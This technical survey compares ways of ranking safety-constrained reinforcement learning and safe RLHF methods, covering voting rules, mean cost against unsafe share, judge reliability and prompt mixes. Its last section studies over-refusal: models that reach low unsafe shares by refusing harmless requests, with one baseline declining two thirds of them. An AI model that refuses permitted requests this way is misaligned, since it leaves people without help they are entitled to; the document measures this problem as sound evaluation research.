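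Across the whole benchmark, the rule ranks methods by their share of safe tasks and uses return only to break ties. PPO-Lagrangian then ranks first and P3O fourth. This version gives small violations a lot of weight. FOCOPS had four violations, two of them by 0.1. Without those two, it would have only one fewer safe task than PPO-Lagrangian.

The 2017 competition in constrained optimization at the Congress on Evolutionary Computation put safety first within each problem. According to *Multiobjective Optimization Differential Evolution Enhanced with Principle Component Analysis for Constrained Optimization* (2018), the organizers ranked algorithms on each of 28 problems by how often they met the limits, then by average violation, then by average objective value. They also ranked the algorithms by their median solutions, and added up all the ranks. An algorithm could therefore make up for breaking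 the limits on one problem by gaining a few places on others.

An evaluator can also decline to name a winner. *BCPPO* (2026) compares seven methods on five tasks by return and by CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes. In 13 of 30 comparisons with a rival, the proposed method did at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. In the other 17, one method had the better return and the other had the lower CVaR. The paper therefore claims only that no rival beat its method on both measures in any task. This claim is weaker than a first-place ranking, but it doesn't depend on how a reader weighs return against harm. Reporting CVaR also mattered because 18 of the 175 trained policies met the limit on mean cost but exceeded it in CVaR.

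### Average ranks and votes

Returns on different tasks have no common scale, so one option is to use only the order of the methods on each task. The simplest such rule is to average each method's ranks. With the safety-first order on each CRAX task, PPO-Lagrangian has a mean rank of 3.02, P3O 3.10, the PID version 3.60 and FOCOPS 3.94. PPO-Lagrangian leads because it never ranks below fifth of the eight methods, whereas P3O is sixth or seventh on three tasks. But P3O beats PPO-Lagrangian on most tasks, so counting pairwise wins gives a different first place from the same 24 orders.

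The mean rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Without the PID version, P3O would lead PPO-Lagrangian with a mean rank of 2.69 against 2.71, although neither method's results would have changed. *Absolute Ranking* (2024) points out that neighboring methods are also always one rank apart, no matter how much their results differ.

These gaps are also too small to trust. P3O leads PPO-Lagrangian 14 to 10, but its wins include one by 1% on the hardest level of Walker Pathway and the one by 0.1 on Spider Lift. If PPO-Lagrangian had won both, the methods would be tied at 12.

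*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the methods. Counting the tasks each method wins is then plurality voting, where only first choices count. The mean rank is equivalent to the Borda count, which gives points for each place. Under Condorcet voting, the winner is instead the method that beats every other head to head, if there is one.

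On 54 Atari games, nine voting rules all ranked an agent called Rainbow first. Of the eight agents, only A3C changed position relative to the others. It ranked second under plurality, because it came first on many games, but fifth under Borda count. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that voting discards the size of the differences between agents. For safety, this means that a method with a cost of 26 and one with a cost of 2,600 can lose to a safe method by the same amount.

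Voting rules also differ in how easily a developer can manipulate them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on directly to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard. On 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 language models, the typical model needed 13 tasks when the leaderboard used the mean score, 12 when it used majority comparisons, and 22 when it used the mean win rate. The mean win rate orders models as the mean rank does when there are no ties. An evaluator who suspects that developers tuned their methods to particular tasks therefore has a reason to use the mean rank, even though it depends on the other entrants.

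### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Head-to-head comparisons avoid that dependence, but they may not produce an order at all. Take three methods and three tasks, with a threshold of 25 on each:

| Task | A: return, cost | B: return, cost | C: return, cost | Safety-first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 20 | 80, 20 | 70, 20 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 95, 40 | 80, 20 | 60, 15 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 60, 22 | 50, 24 | 85, 24 | C, A, B |

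Suppose method A beats method B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats method C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Whichever method the evaluator ranks first, another beats it on two of the three tasks. Averaging the ranks doesn't settle the order, because each method's mean rank is 2.

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is a general problem. Suppose there are at least three methods and two tasks, and a rule uses only each task's order of the methods. No such rule can do all of the following:

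1. Accept every possible combination of orders and always produce a consistent overall ranking.
2. Rank A above B whenever every task does.
3. Decide between A and B only by how the tasks order those two.
4. Avoid letting a single task dictate the result.

Majority comparison fails the first requirement when the pairwise results form a cycle. The mean rank fails the third, which is why removing the PID version could change the order of P3O and PPO-Lagrangian.

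The theorem covers only rules that use just the order of methods on each task, so it doesn't make all overall rankings arbitrary. *Absolute Ranking* notes that evaluators usually have the underlying measurements. For example, methods can be ranked by the share of tasks on which their cost stays within a fixed threshold, and adding a method then cannot change how two others compare. Mean normalized cost has the same advantage. Returns are harder to handle this way because they need fixed reference points before they can be averaged.

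The theorem also does not imply that a particular benchmark contains a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested majority comparisons on language-model results, treating measures such as accuracy and running time as the voters. The comparisons gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random orders. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, which often conflict, the rankings were consistent in 81% of cases. The 24 CRAX tasks contain no cycle, and their majority order is P3O, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version, FOCOPS, CRPO, PPO-Cost, PPO-Sauté and PPO.

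If there is a cycle, they recommend first checking whether one candidate beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator should report the smallest group whose members each beat every candidate outside it, and choose within that group by what matters most for the application. In the example above, the group contains all three methods. If the application requires safety on every task, A is ruled out because its cost on task 2 is 40, and B beats C on two of the three tasks.

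### Choosing a rule for the claim

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022), an earlier set of voting rules for benchmarks, also concludes that the choice of rule may depend on the purpose. For safety-constrained methods, the main options and their results on CRAX are:

| Claim about a method | Suitable rule | First on CRAX |
|---|---|---|
| It is most often the best safe choice | Number of wins | P3O |
| It beats each rival on most tasks | Head-to-head comparison, safety first | P3O |
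| It is usually among the better methods | Mean rank, safety first | PPO-Lagrangian, by 0.08 |
| It stays within the limit on most tasks | Share of tasks kept safe | PPO-Lagrangian |
| It stays within the limit on every task | Highest normalized cost | None |
| It does the least total harm if all tasks are equally common | Mean cost | FOCOPS |

A weighted score like SafeOR-Gym's fits none of these claims, because it requires agreement on how much return offsets a given amount of harm. For a claim about typical return, the interquartile mean with resampled intervals is a good choice, provided the evaluator first excludes the methods that fail the safety requirement and calculates the mean from returns alone. If one task matters far more than the others in the application, the evaluator should rank the methods on that task alone.

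## Constrained fine-tuning: average harm against the share of harmful answers

Averaging also matters within a single evaluation of a language model, where the average is over answers instead of tasks. The usual constraint limits mean cost, but someone about to release a model may care more about the unsafe share, the percentage of answers that the cost model scores as harmful. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders.

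### A cost scale with a meaningful zero

In *Safe RLHF*, the cost model learns from safety labels as well as from comparisons of harmfulness. Crowdworkers labeled each answer safe or harmful, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. If $y_w$ is the more harmful of two answers to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the less harmful, a comparison adds this term to the loss:

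$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters here, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. The labels remove that freedom. With $s = 1$ for a harmful answer and $s = -1$ for a safe one, each answer adds

$$-\log \sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big).$$

This term is small when harmful answers score well above zero and safe ones well below, so zero becomes the boundary between them. On test data, the cost models from the three rounds of training put 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of answers on the correct side of zero.

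The original goal of Safe RLHF was to keep the harm score, called cost, at or below zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so the method limits the mean cost instead, with an adjustable offset to make the limit stricter. In tests with GPT-4 as judge, adjusting the Lagrange multiplier during training gave a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100.

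Limiting average harm also reduced the share of harmful answers. Three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, cut the share of answers that human labelers called harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round continued from the last with new prompts and labels, so the three rounds form a single run. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a related preference dataset, also reports that Safe RLHF shifted Alpaca-7B's costs downward, as measured by a fixed cost model.

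### How very safe answers offset harmful ones

Suppose two models answer the same ten prompts. Model A scores −3 on eight and +4 on two. Model B scores −1 on nine and +1 on one.

| Measure | A | B | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | −1.6 | −0.8 | A |
| Unsafe share | 20% | 10% | B |
| Mean excess (costs below 0 count as 0) | 0.8 | 0.1 | B |
| Highest cost | 4 | 1 | B |

With a limit of −1 on mean cost, only A passes, although it gives twice as many harmful answers as B. With a limit of 0, both pass. No limit on mean cost lets B pass alone, but a limit of 15% on the share of harmful answers does.

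Averaging lets very safe answers offset harmful ones, which is a bigger problem here than in robot tasks. A robot's cost cannot fall below zero, so with a threshold of 25, an episode with zero cost can offset at most 25 units of excess in other episodes. An answer's score has no lower limit. If A's safe answers could score no lower than −1, its mean would rise to 0 and B would rank as safer. The harmfulness comparisons support the claim that an answer at −3 is less harmful than one at −1, but not the claim that it makes up for a harmful answer to somebody else.

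A strict limit on the mean does restrict the unsafe share somewhat. If no answer scores below $-M$ and the mean is at most $-m$, then

$$P(C > 0) \;\le\; 1 - \frac{m}{M}.$$

If the lowest possible score is −20, a limit of −10 on the average score guarantees only that no more than half the answers are harmful, and a limit of 0 guarantees nothing about that share.

Li and colleagues argue that the mean can also mislead when the cost model is trained on comparisons, because such a model can order episodes correctly but get the sizes of the costs wrong. True costs often include a few very large values, whereas the learned scores tend to be more symmetric, so the estimated mean can be too low and an unsafe policy can pass. Their argument is about control tasks, but they cite Safe RLHF's cost model as another example of one trained this way. The unsafe share does not depend on the sizes of the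 scores, but it does depend on whether zero correctly separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

### Penalizing each harmful answer

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, replaces the cost in the penalty with its positive part, so that a safe answer earns no credit:

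$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The last term keeps the model close to the one it started from. The average of the positive part is zero only if practically every answer is safe. Until then, the penalty weight $\lambda$ grows up to a cap, and unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it never falls. In each training batch, RePO trains on safe answers for helpfulness alone and applies the penalty only to harmful ones.

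To test whether offsetting happens in practice, Peng and colleagues chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's mean cost was already below zero, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF made little further progress on safety. Late in training, about a third of its answers were still unsafe, compared with a few in each batch of 128 for RePO. These figures come from training curves averaged over five seeds.

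The main comparison adds SACPO, which trains on preference pairs directly, without reinforcement learning:

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Unsafe share, cost model | Unsafe share, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.5 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.3 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.9 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
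| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.9 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.1 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.4 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

RePO is safest on both starting models, whether measured by mean cost (the older measure) or by the cost model's unsafe share (the newer one). The two measures rank the six trained models in the same order, except for Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and RePO on Llama, which nearly tie in mean cost. Offsetting therefore had little effect on the ranking here, though it had a large effect on the specially chosen prompts.

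RePO trained on the same cost model that scored the answers, which could favor RePO. GPT-4o, judging mostly different prompts, also ranks RePO first, so its lead probably isn't due only to that cost model. But on Alpaca-7B, GPT-4o ranks SACPO above Safe RLHF, reversing the cost model's order. SACPO did not train against the cost model's scores, which may be why it looks worse when that model scores the answers.

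It is less clear that the positive part explains RePO's lead. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of that one change, but on Llama they trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF. They also kept Safe RLHF's multiplier at 1 or above, so its penalty always applied. That may be why Safe RLHF's mean cost ended at −6.9 rather than near the limit of 0. On Alpaca-7B, the two baselines are single models that other groups released, and the table gives no spread between runs.

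### Asking for confidence in the mean

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness. A mean cost measured on a sample of prompts may be below the limit by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and, after training, calculates an upper confidence bound on the mean cost over those prompts. It returns the model only if

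$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \;\le\; d,$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of cost over $m$ held-out answers, $t$ is a quantile of Student's distribution and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. If the prompts in use resemble the held-out ones and the sample is large enough, the chance of returning a model whose mean cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$.

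The guarantee covers only the mean, so very low harm scores can still offset high ones. Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 held-out prompts, with the same mix of scores as before. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on the mean score is −1.49 for A and −0.78 for B. With a limit of −1, A still passes the test and B still fails.

The training stage discourages offsetting somewhat, because it adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. The multiple is deliberately large to make the model more likely to pass the final test. With batches of 64 and 4,000 held-out prompts, it would be about 0.69. A would score +0.33 because its costs vary so much, and B would score −0.39. With a limit of 0, training would push A, but not B, to change.

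HC-RLHF's cost model also learns from comparisons alone, without the safety labels, so its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1.2 to every score in the example would not change any of the comparisons. But B's nine answers at −1 would score +0.2, raising its unsafe share from 10% to 100%, while A's would stay at 20%. The order by mean cost would not change, but B would no longer meet a limit of 0. An unsafe share from such a model needs to be checked against human labels before it is read as a share of harmful answers.

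Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF by training three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on the BeaverTails preference data. The cost model used in training rated 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe, a higher share than for Safe RLHF. GPT-4 also compared the harmlessness of the two methods' Llama 3.2-3B answers to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 25. If the methods were equal, a gap that large among the 75 decided comparisons would arise about 6% of the time, so this is only moderate evidence that HC-RLHF is less harmful. The evidence that it is more helpful is stronger, with 55 wins and 30 losses.

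Thirty training runs of Qwen2-1.5B tested HC-RLHF's guarantee, with a limit of 0 and an accepted error rate of 10%. No run returned an unsafe model. With zero failures in 30 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. This supports the guarantee for this model and dataset, but it does not show an advantage over Safe RLHF, because the test covered only HC-RLHF.

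### Constraining the whole distribution

RAD, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, introduced, compares the trained model's costs with those of the starting model rank by rank. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost at rank $q$ when answers are in order from lowest to highest cost. The trained model is at least as safe throughout the distribution if its cost is no higher at any rank. RAD measures progress toward this as

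$$L_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{start}}(q) - Q_{\text{trained}}(q)\big)_+\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as 0, $w(q)$ sets how much each rank matters, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement.

This constraint counts only the ranks where the trained model improved, so it is weaker than it may appear. Suppose B is the starting model and A the trained one, with equal weight on every rank. A is 2 points better on the lowest 80% of ranks, so $L_w$ is 1.6, and A satisfies a $\kappa$ of 1.5 despite having twice the unsafe share. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth fixes this, since A does not improve there and $L_w$ is 0. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues prove that the constraint guarantees an improvement of $\kappa$ in the matching risk measure only if no rank with weight gets worse. They say that any worsening typically shrinks toward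 zero as training converges.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, three seeds each, and compared them with Safe RLHF, whose unsafe share was 7%. A positive number in the third column means RAD had the lower mean cost. The last column shows results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, where GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| Weight on | Unsafe share | Advantage in mean cost | Wins, losses on HarmBench |
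|---|---|---|---|
| All ranks equally | 8% ± 5 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 38%, 40% |
| Ranks near the 90th percentile | 12% ± 10 | −66.1 ± 46.7 | 40%, 32% |
| Worst tenth only (CVaR) | 3% ± 0 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 29%, 25% |
| Higher ranks, linear | 6% ± 3 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | 34%, 29% |
| Higher ranks, Wang | 4% ± 0 | +5.7 ± 5.0 | 25%, 26% |
| Higher ranks, power | 4% ± 1 | −3.5 ± 6.3 | 30%, 21% |
| Higher ranks, exponential | 4% ± 1 | +8.2 ± 11.0 | 28%, 20% |

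The CVaR version is a published case of the reversal in the ten-prompt example. Its unsafe share is less than half of Safe RLHF's, but its mean cost is higher. The sizes in the third column include an arbitrary scale factor, but both methods are on the same scale. Safe RLHF reduced mean cost from the starting model by 138.5, and the CVaR version reduced it by 126.8, about 92% as much. The reversal is much larger than the spread between seeds, although three runs per method are too few to confirm it.

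Three other weightings also beat Safe RLHF on only one of the two measures, but their differences in mean cost are within the noise. Only the Wang and exponential versions beat it on both. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues describe RAD as giving more safe answers than Safe RLHF, but this holds for only five of the seven weightings. Picking the best of the seven after seeing the results would also favor RAD.

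Both the unsafe share and the mean cost come from the cost model used in training. On HarmBench, whose prompts and judge were not used in training, the CVaR version's lead shrinks to 4 points, with spreads of 7 to 8 points. The power and exponential versions have clearer leads of 8 to 10 points. Under the training reward model, these two are also about as helpful as Safe RLHF, but the CVaR version is less helpful. An evaluator who set a loose limit on mean cost and then ranked by helpfulness would therefore place Safe RLHF above the CVaR version.

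RAD uses a simpler training algorithm than Safe RLHF, which could also affect the results. The version of RAD with equal weights partly tests this, because it targets mean cost as Safe RLHF does. Its results are close to Safe RLHF's, so the algorithm alone probably doesn't explain why the better versions of RAD give a smaller share of unsafe answers.

### Changing the limit

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B with five limits on mean cost, once per method at each limit:

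| Limit on mean cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| HC-RLHF | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

At the three looser limits, both methods qualify and their order depends on helpfulness. At the two stricter limits, only HC-RLHF qualifies, partly because it trains with a safety margin while Safe RLHF aims at the limit. A stricter training target, as suggested earlier for FOCOPS, could give Safe RLHF a margin too. The pass-or-fail results also don't show how far Safe RLHF was from meeting the two stricter limits, and since there was only one run at each limit, it might have passed with another seed.

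The RAD study used only one setting for each method, a $\kappa$ of 10 for RAD and a limit of −10 for Safe RLHF. These settings match for the equal-weight version of RAD because the starting model's mean cost was about 0. For the CVaR version, a $\kappa$ of 10 requires a 10-point improvement in the worst tenth of answers but does not limit the mean. The constraint therefore allows this version's higher mean cost, and a larger $\kappa$ might have lowered both the mean cost and the cost of the worst tenth.

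A result from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* helps explain why strict limits are harder to meet. For the ideal model at penalty weight $\lambda$,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[C]}{d\lambda} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid x)\big].$$

Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ lowers mean cost quickly when the model's possible answers to a prompt range from safe to harmful, but has little effect once nearly all of them have similar costs. The paper tested this by sampling several answers from a fixed model and keeping the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. On Llama 3.2-3B, a $\lambda$ of about 0.6 just met the limit. Lower values violated it, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

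In the same paper, Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods tested, according to both GPT-4o-mini and reward and cost models not used in training. The comparison included methods that steer a model while it generates text, but not RePO, HC-RLHF or RAD. The papers on those three methods don't compare them with one another, and they use different cost models, so their published mean costs and shares of unsafe answers can't be used to rank the methods. A direct comparison would require training the same starting model with each method at several limits, with at least five runs per limit, and reporting helpfulness, mean cost and the share of answers that human labelers call harmful.

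## Constrained fine-tuning: judges, prompt sets and refusals

Two evaluators who both report the share of unsafe responses can rank the same fine-tuned models differently if they use different judges, prompts or ways of counting refusals.

### Replacing the cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* introduces CS-RLHF, a modified version of Safe RLHF. CS-RLHF trains its cost model only on answers that people labeled safe or unsafe, without comparisons of harmfulness. It also replaces Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while mean cost exceeds the limit.

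The argument against comparisons is that they can push a safe answer's score above zero. Suppose people label an answer safe but consider it more harmful than another safe answer, which scores −0.9. The comparison raises the answer's score, while the label lowers it. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, training settles at the score $C$ that satisfies

$$\sigma(C) = \frac{N}{K}\,\sigma(-0.9 - C).$$

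With one comparison per label, $C$ is −0.45, which still counts as safe. With two, $C$ is about 0.1, so the cost model misclassifies a safe answer as harmful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gets two comparisons per label from five answers to one prompt, which form ten pairs. But the calculation treats all ten pairs as comparisons between the same two answers, and it leaves out comparisons with harmful answers, which would lower $C$. The error is possible, but the example doesn't show how common it is.

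In the main test, both methods answered the same 1,000 prompts and both cost models scored the answers:

| Answers from | Unsafe share, Safe RLHF cost model | Unsafe share, CS-RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 21.4% |
| CS-RLHF | 77.0% | 10.2% |

CS-RLHF ranks as safer under both cost models, but the two models give different unsafe shares, which matters once there is a limit. With a limit of 25%, both methods pass under the CS-RLHF cost model, so helpfulness decides the ranking, whereas neither passes under the Safe RLHF cost model.

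Human reviewers confirmed at least 714 of Safe RLHF's answers and 842 of CS-RLHF's as safe, so the true unsafe shares are at most 29% and 16%. On another 1,000 answers with known labels, the Safe RLHF cost model also misclassified 422 of the 466 safe answers as unsafe. The CS-RLHF cost model misclassified 22 of the safe answers as unsafe and 8 of the 534 unsafe answers as safe. The Safe RLHF cost model's accuracy in this test was only 58%, far below what its developers reported. A different version of the model or a different cutoff might explain the gap.

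People also compared answers to 1,172 prompts side by side. P-SACPO is a variant of SACPO, the preference-pair method mentioned earlier. Each cell gives wins for CS-RLHF, wins for the other method, and ties:

| Compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 677, 455, 40 | 602, 503, 67 |
| SACPO | 554, 509, 109 | 695, 461, 16 |
| P-SACPO | 127, 97, 948 | 432, 258, 482 |

CS-RLHF leads in every comparison, but its harmlessness lead over SACPO is only weak evidence that it is more harmless. If the two were equally harmless, a gap at least that large would arise about 17% of the time. The prompts may also favor CS-RLHF because they came from the same collection as the cost model's training data, though they were not the same examples.

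The choice of cost model affects training as well as scoring. In a separate test with human labels, 64.0% of Safe RLHF's answers were safe. This rose to 75.3% with the new cost model, 70.3% with the fixed penalty, and 93.6% with both.

### How well judges agree with people

In some recent studies, language-model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges and people gave an answer the same severity score on a 1-to-5 scale in 86.7% of comparisons, and pairs of people did so in 84.3%. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found 86.7% agreement between the judge and people, and 88.9% between people.

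Raw agreement can mislead when unsafe answers are rare. Two judges in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) agreed on 95.2% of 250 answers. Since only about 8% of the answers were unsafe, random labels at that rate would agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two judges had a kappa of 0.67, and the main judge had 0.86 with a human labeler on a different sample.

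Other judges agree much less. Among the seven judges in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), kappa was 0.67 for one pair and 0.03 for another. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges were unanimous on only about 22% of labels. If all the labels were yes-or-no, coin tosses would be unanimous about 25% of the time. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence.

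### When disagreement changes the order

Changing the judge usually affects scores more than rankings, and mainly reorders models that were already close. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on how models handle physical risks, rescored five models' answers with two other judges. One judge gave the same ranking on both test sets, while the other changed the ranking on one set, where three models had been within 1.9 points of each other. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI comparison of two safety-training methods, human reviewers' verdicts were consistent with the automatic grader's.

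The judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had one judge label them under 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The measured unsafe share for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. It stayed the least safe model throughout, but models in the middle changed places:

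| Judge's instructions | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each claim, expert role, wording 1 | 7.9% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Check each claim, neutral role, wording 2 | 11.9% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Assess the whole answer, expert role, wording 1 | 15.0% | 11.6% | 16.8% |

Each row gives a different order, although Claude's lead over Kimi in the middle row is only two or three answers. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which instructions are most accurate.

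A language-model judge may also fail to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the two correlated at 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that GPT-4 tends to rate safer models as more helpful. A ranking that relies on such a judge can hide how much helpfulness a method gave up for safety.

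### A judge that misreads one style

A judge can agree with people most of the time and still reverse an order if it makes more errors on one method's style of answer. If a share $p$ of a method's answers is harmful, and the judge misses a share $m$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the measured unsafe share is

$$(1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose that 10% of method A's answers and 15% of method B's are harmful, and that the judge misses a tenth of the harmful answers from each. A often explains why a request is dangerous, and the judge wrongly labels 12% of A's harmless answers as harmful, compared with 2% of B's. The measured unsafe shares are then 19.8% for A and 15.2% for B, so B ranks as safer even though more of its answers are harmful. The ranking is wrong even though the judge labels 92.5% of all the answers correctly.

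That figure is close to the accuracy of a real judge. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared several versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Its judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched human labels on 93% of 200 answers, and three other judges matched them on 82% to 91%.

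The judge, GPT-4o-mini, made 14 errors, and in 13 of them it called a harmful answer safe. Kumar and colleagues argue that the measured lead of their own method, Staged-Competence, over standard DPO is therefore too small, because DPO produces more harmful answers for the judge to miss. Their argument holds if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from both methods, in which case the lead would be about 16 points instead of the measured 13.6.

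But the sample had 100 answers that the judge had called safe and 100 that it had called unsafe. If 13% of the "safe" labels are wrong for both methods, Staged-Competence has more wrong labels to correct, and its lead shrinks to about 12 points. It stays ahead either way, but a comparison with a smaller gap would need a separate error rate for each method. Assuming equal error rates is risky, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy varied with the model whose answers they labeled.

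### Which prompts to include

The unsafe share is an average over prompts, so the mix of prompts affects it. Take two models that are completely safe on ordinary requests but fail on different kinds of risky ones:

| Requests | Model A, unsafe | Model B, unsafe | Everyday mix | Stress-test mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Borderline | 12% | 6% | 10% | 60% |
| Clearly harmful | 2% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

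With the everyday mix, A's unsafe share is 1.4% and B's is 1.6%. With the stress-test mix, A's is 7.6% and B's is 5.6%. The order reverses when the mix has more than four borderline requests for every three clearly harmful ones. Adding ordinary requests lowers both shares but cannot change the order, because both models are safe on them.

In Kumar and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, the choice of prompt set changes which of two close methods ranks higher. The methods, Sequential and Curri-DPO, are both versions of DPO that train on easier examples first. Sequential had fewer harmful answers on SorryBench (30.8% against 34.0%) and HEx-PHI (31.4% against 31.9%), but more on AdvBench (41.2% against 36.4%). Curri-DPO leads narrowly if all three sets count equally (34.1% against 34.5%), but Sequential leads without AdvBench. With three seeds and spreads of one to three points, neither lead is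 reliable. Staged-Competence had the fewest harmful answers on every set.

The mix of requests can also determine how much the judge matters. A quarter of the requests in Zhang's study concerned copyright, and the unsafe share for these varied by 39.6 points across the 12 sets of instructions, compared with less than 6 points for every other category. Copyright therefore accounts for about 10 of the 12 points of variation in the average over all six models. Excluding copyright requests would make the results much steadier, but would change the kind of safety being measured.

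### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A model can get an unsafe share of zero by refusing every request. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a milder version of this problem, in which a fixed penalty weight of 30 brought every answer within the cost model's limit but sharply reduced helpfulness. The unsafe share therefore needs to be reported with the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

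Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, report a case where this second measure changes which method leads. Their baseline, STL, fine-tunes a model on ordinary instructions mixed with refusals of harmful requests. STL-aug adds harmless requests that look harmful. SCANS and Surgical are existing methods for reducing unnecessary refusals. DCR, the proposed method, teaches the model to tell harmful requests from harmless lookalikes before the STL stage. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

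| Method | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless OR-Bench requests answered | Harmless OKTest requests answered | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 95% | 34% | 87% | 50.0 |
| STL-aug | 95% | 53% | 85% | 49.9 |
| SCANS | 94% | 50% | 97% | 45.5 |
| DCR | 94% | 71% | 94% | 45.8 |
| Surgical | 93% | 71% | 96% | 35.7 |

On safety alone, STL ties for first and DCR is one point behind, or about nine of the 938 answers. But STL refuses two thirds of the harmless OR-Bench requests. In a weighted average of the first two columns, DCR overtakes STL once harmless requests have about 3% of the weight. The pattern is the same on Llama-3-8B, where STL scores 93% on safety and answers 59% of the harmless requests, compared with 91% and 85% for DCR. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, DCR beats STL on both measures.

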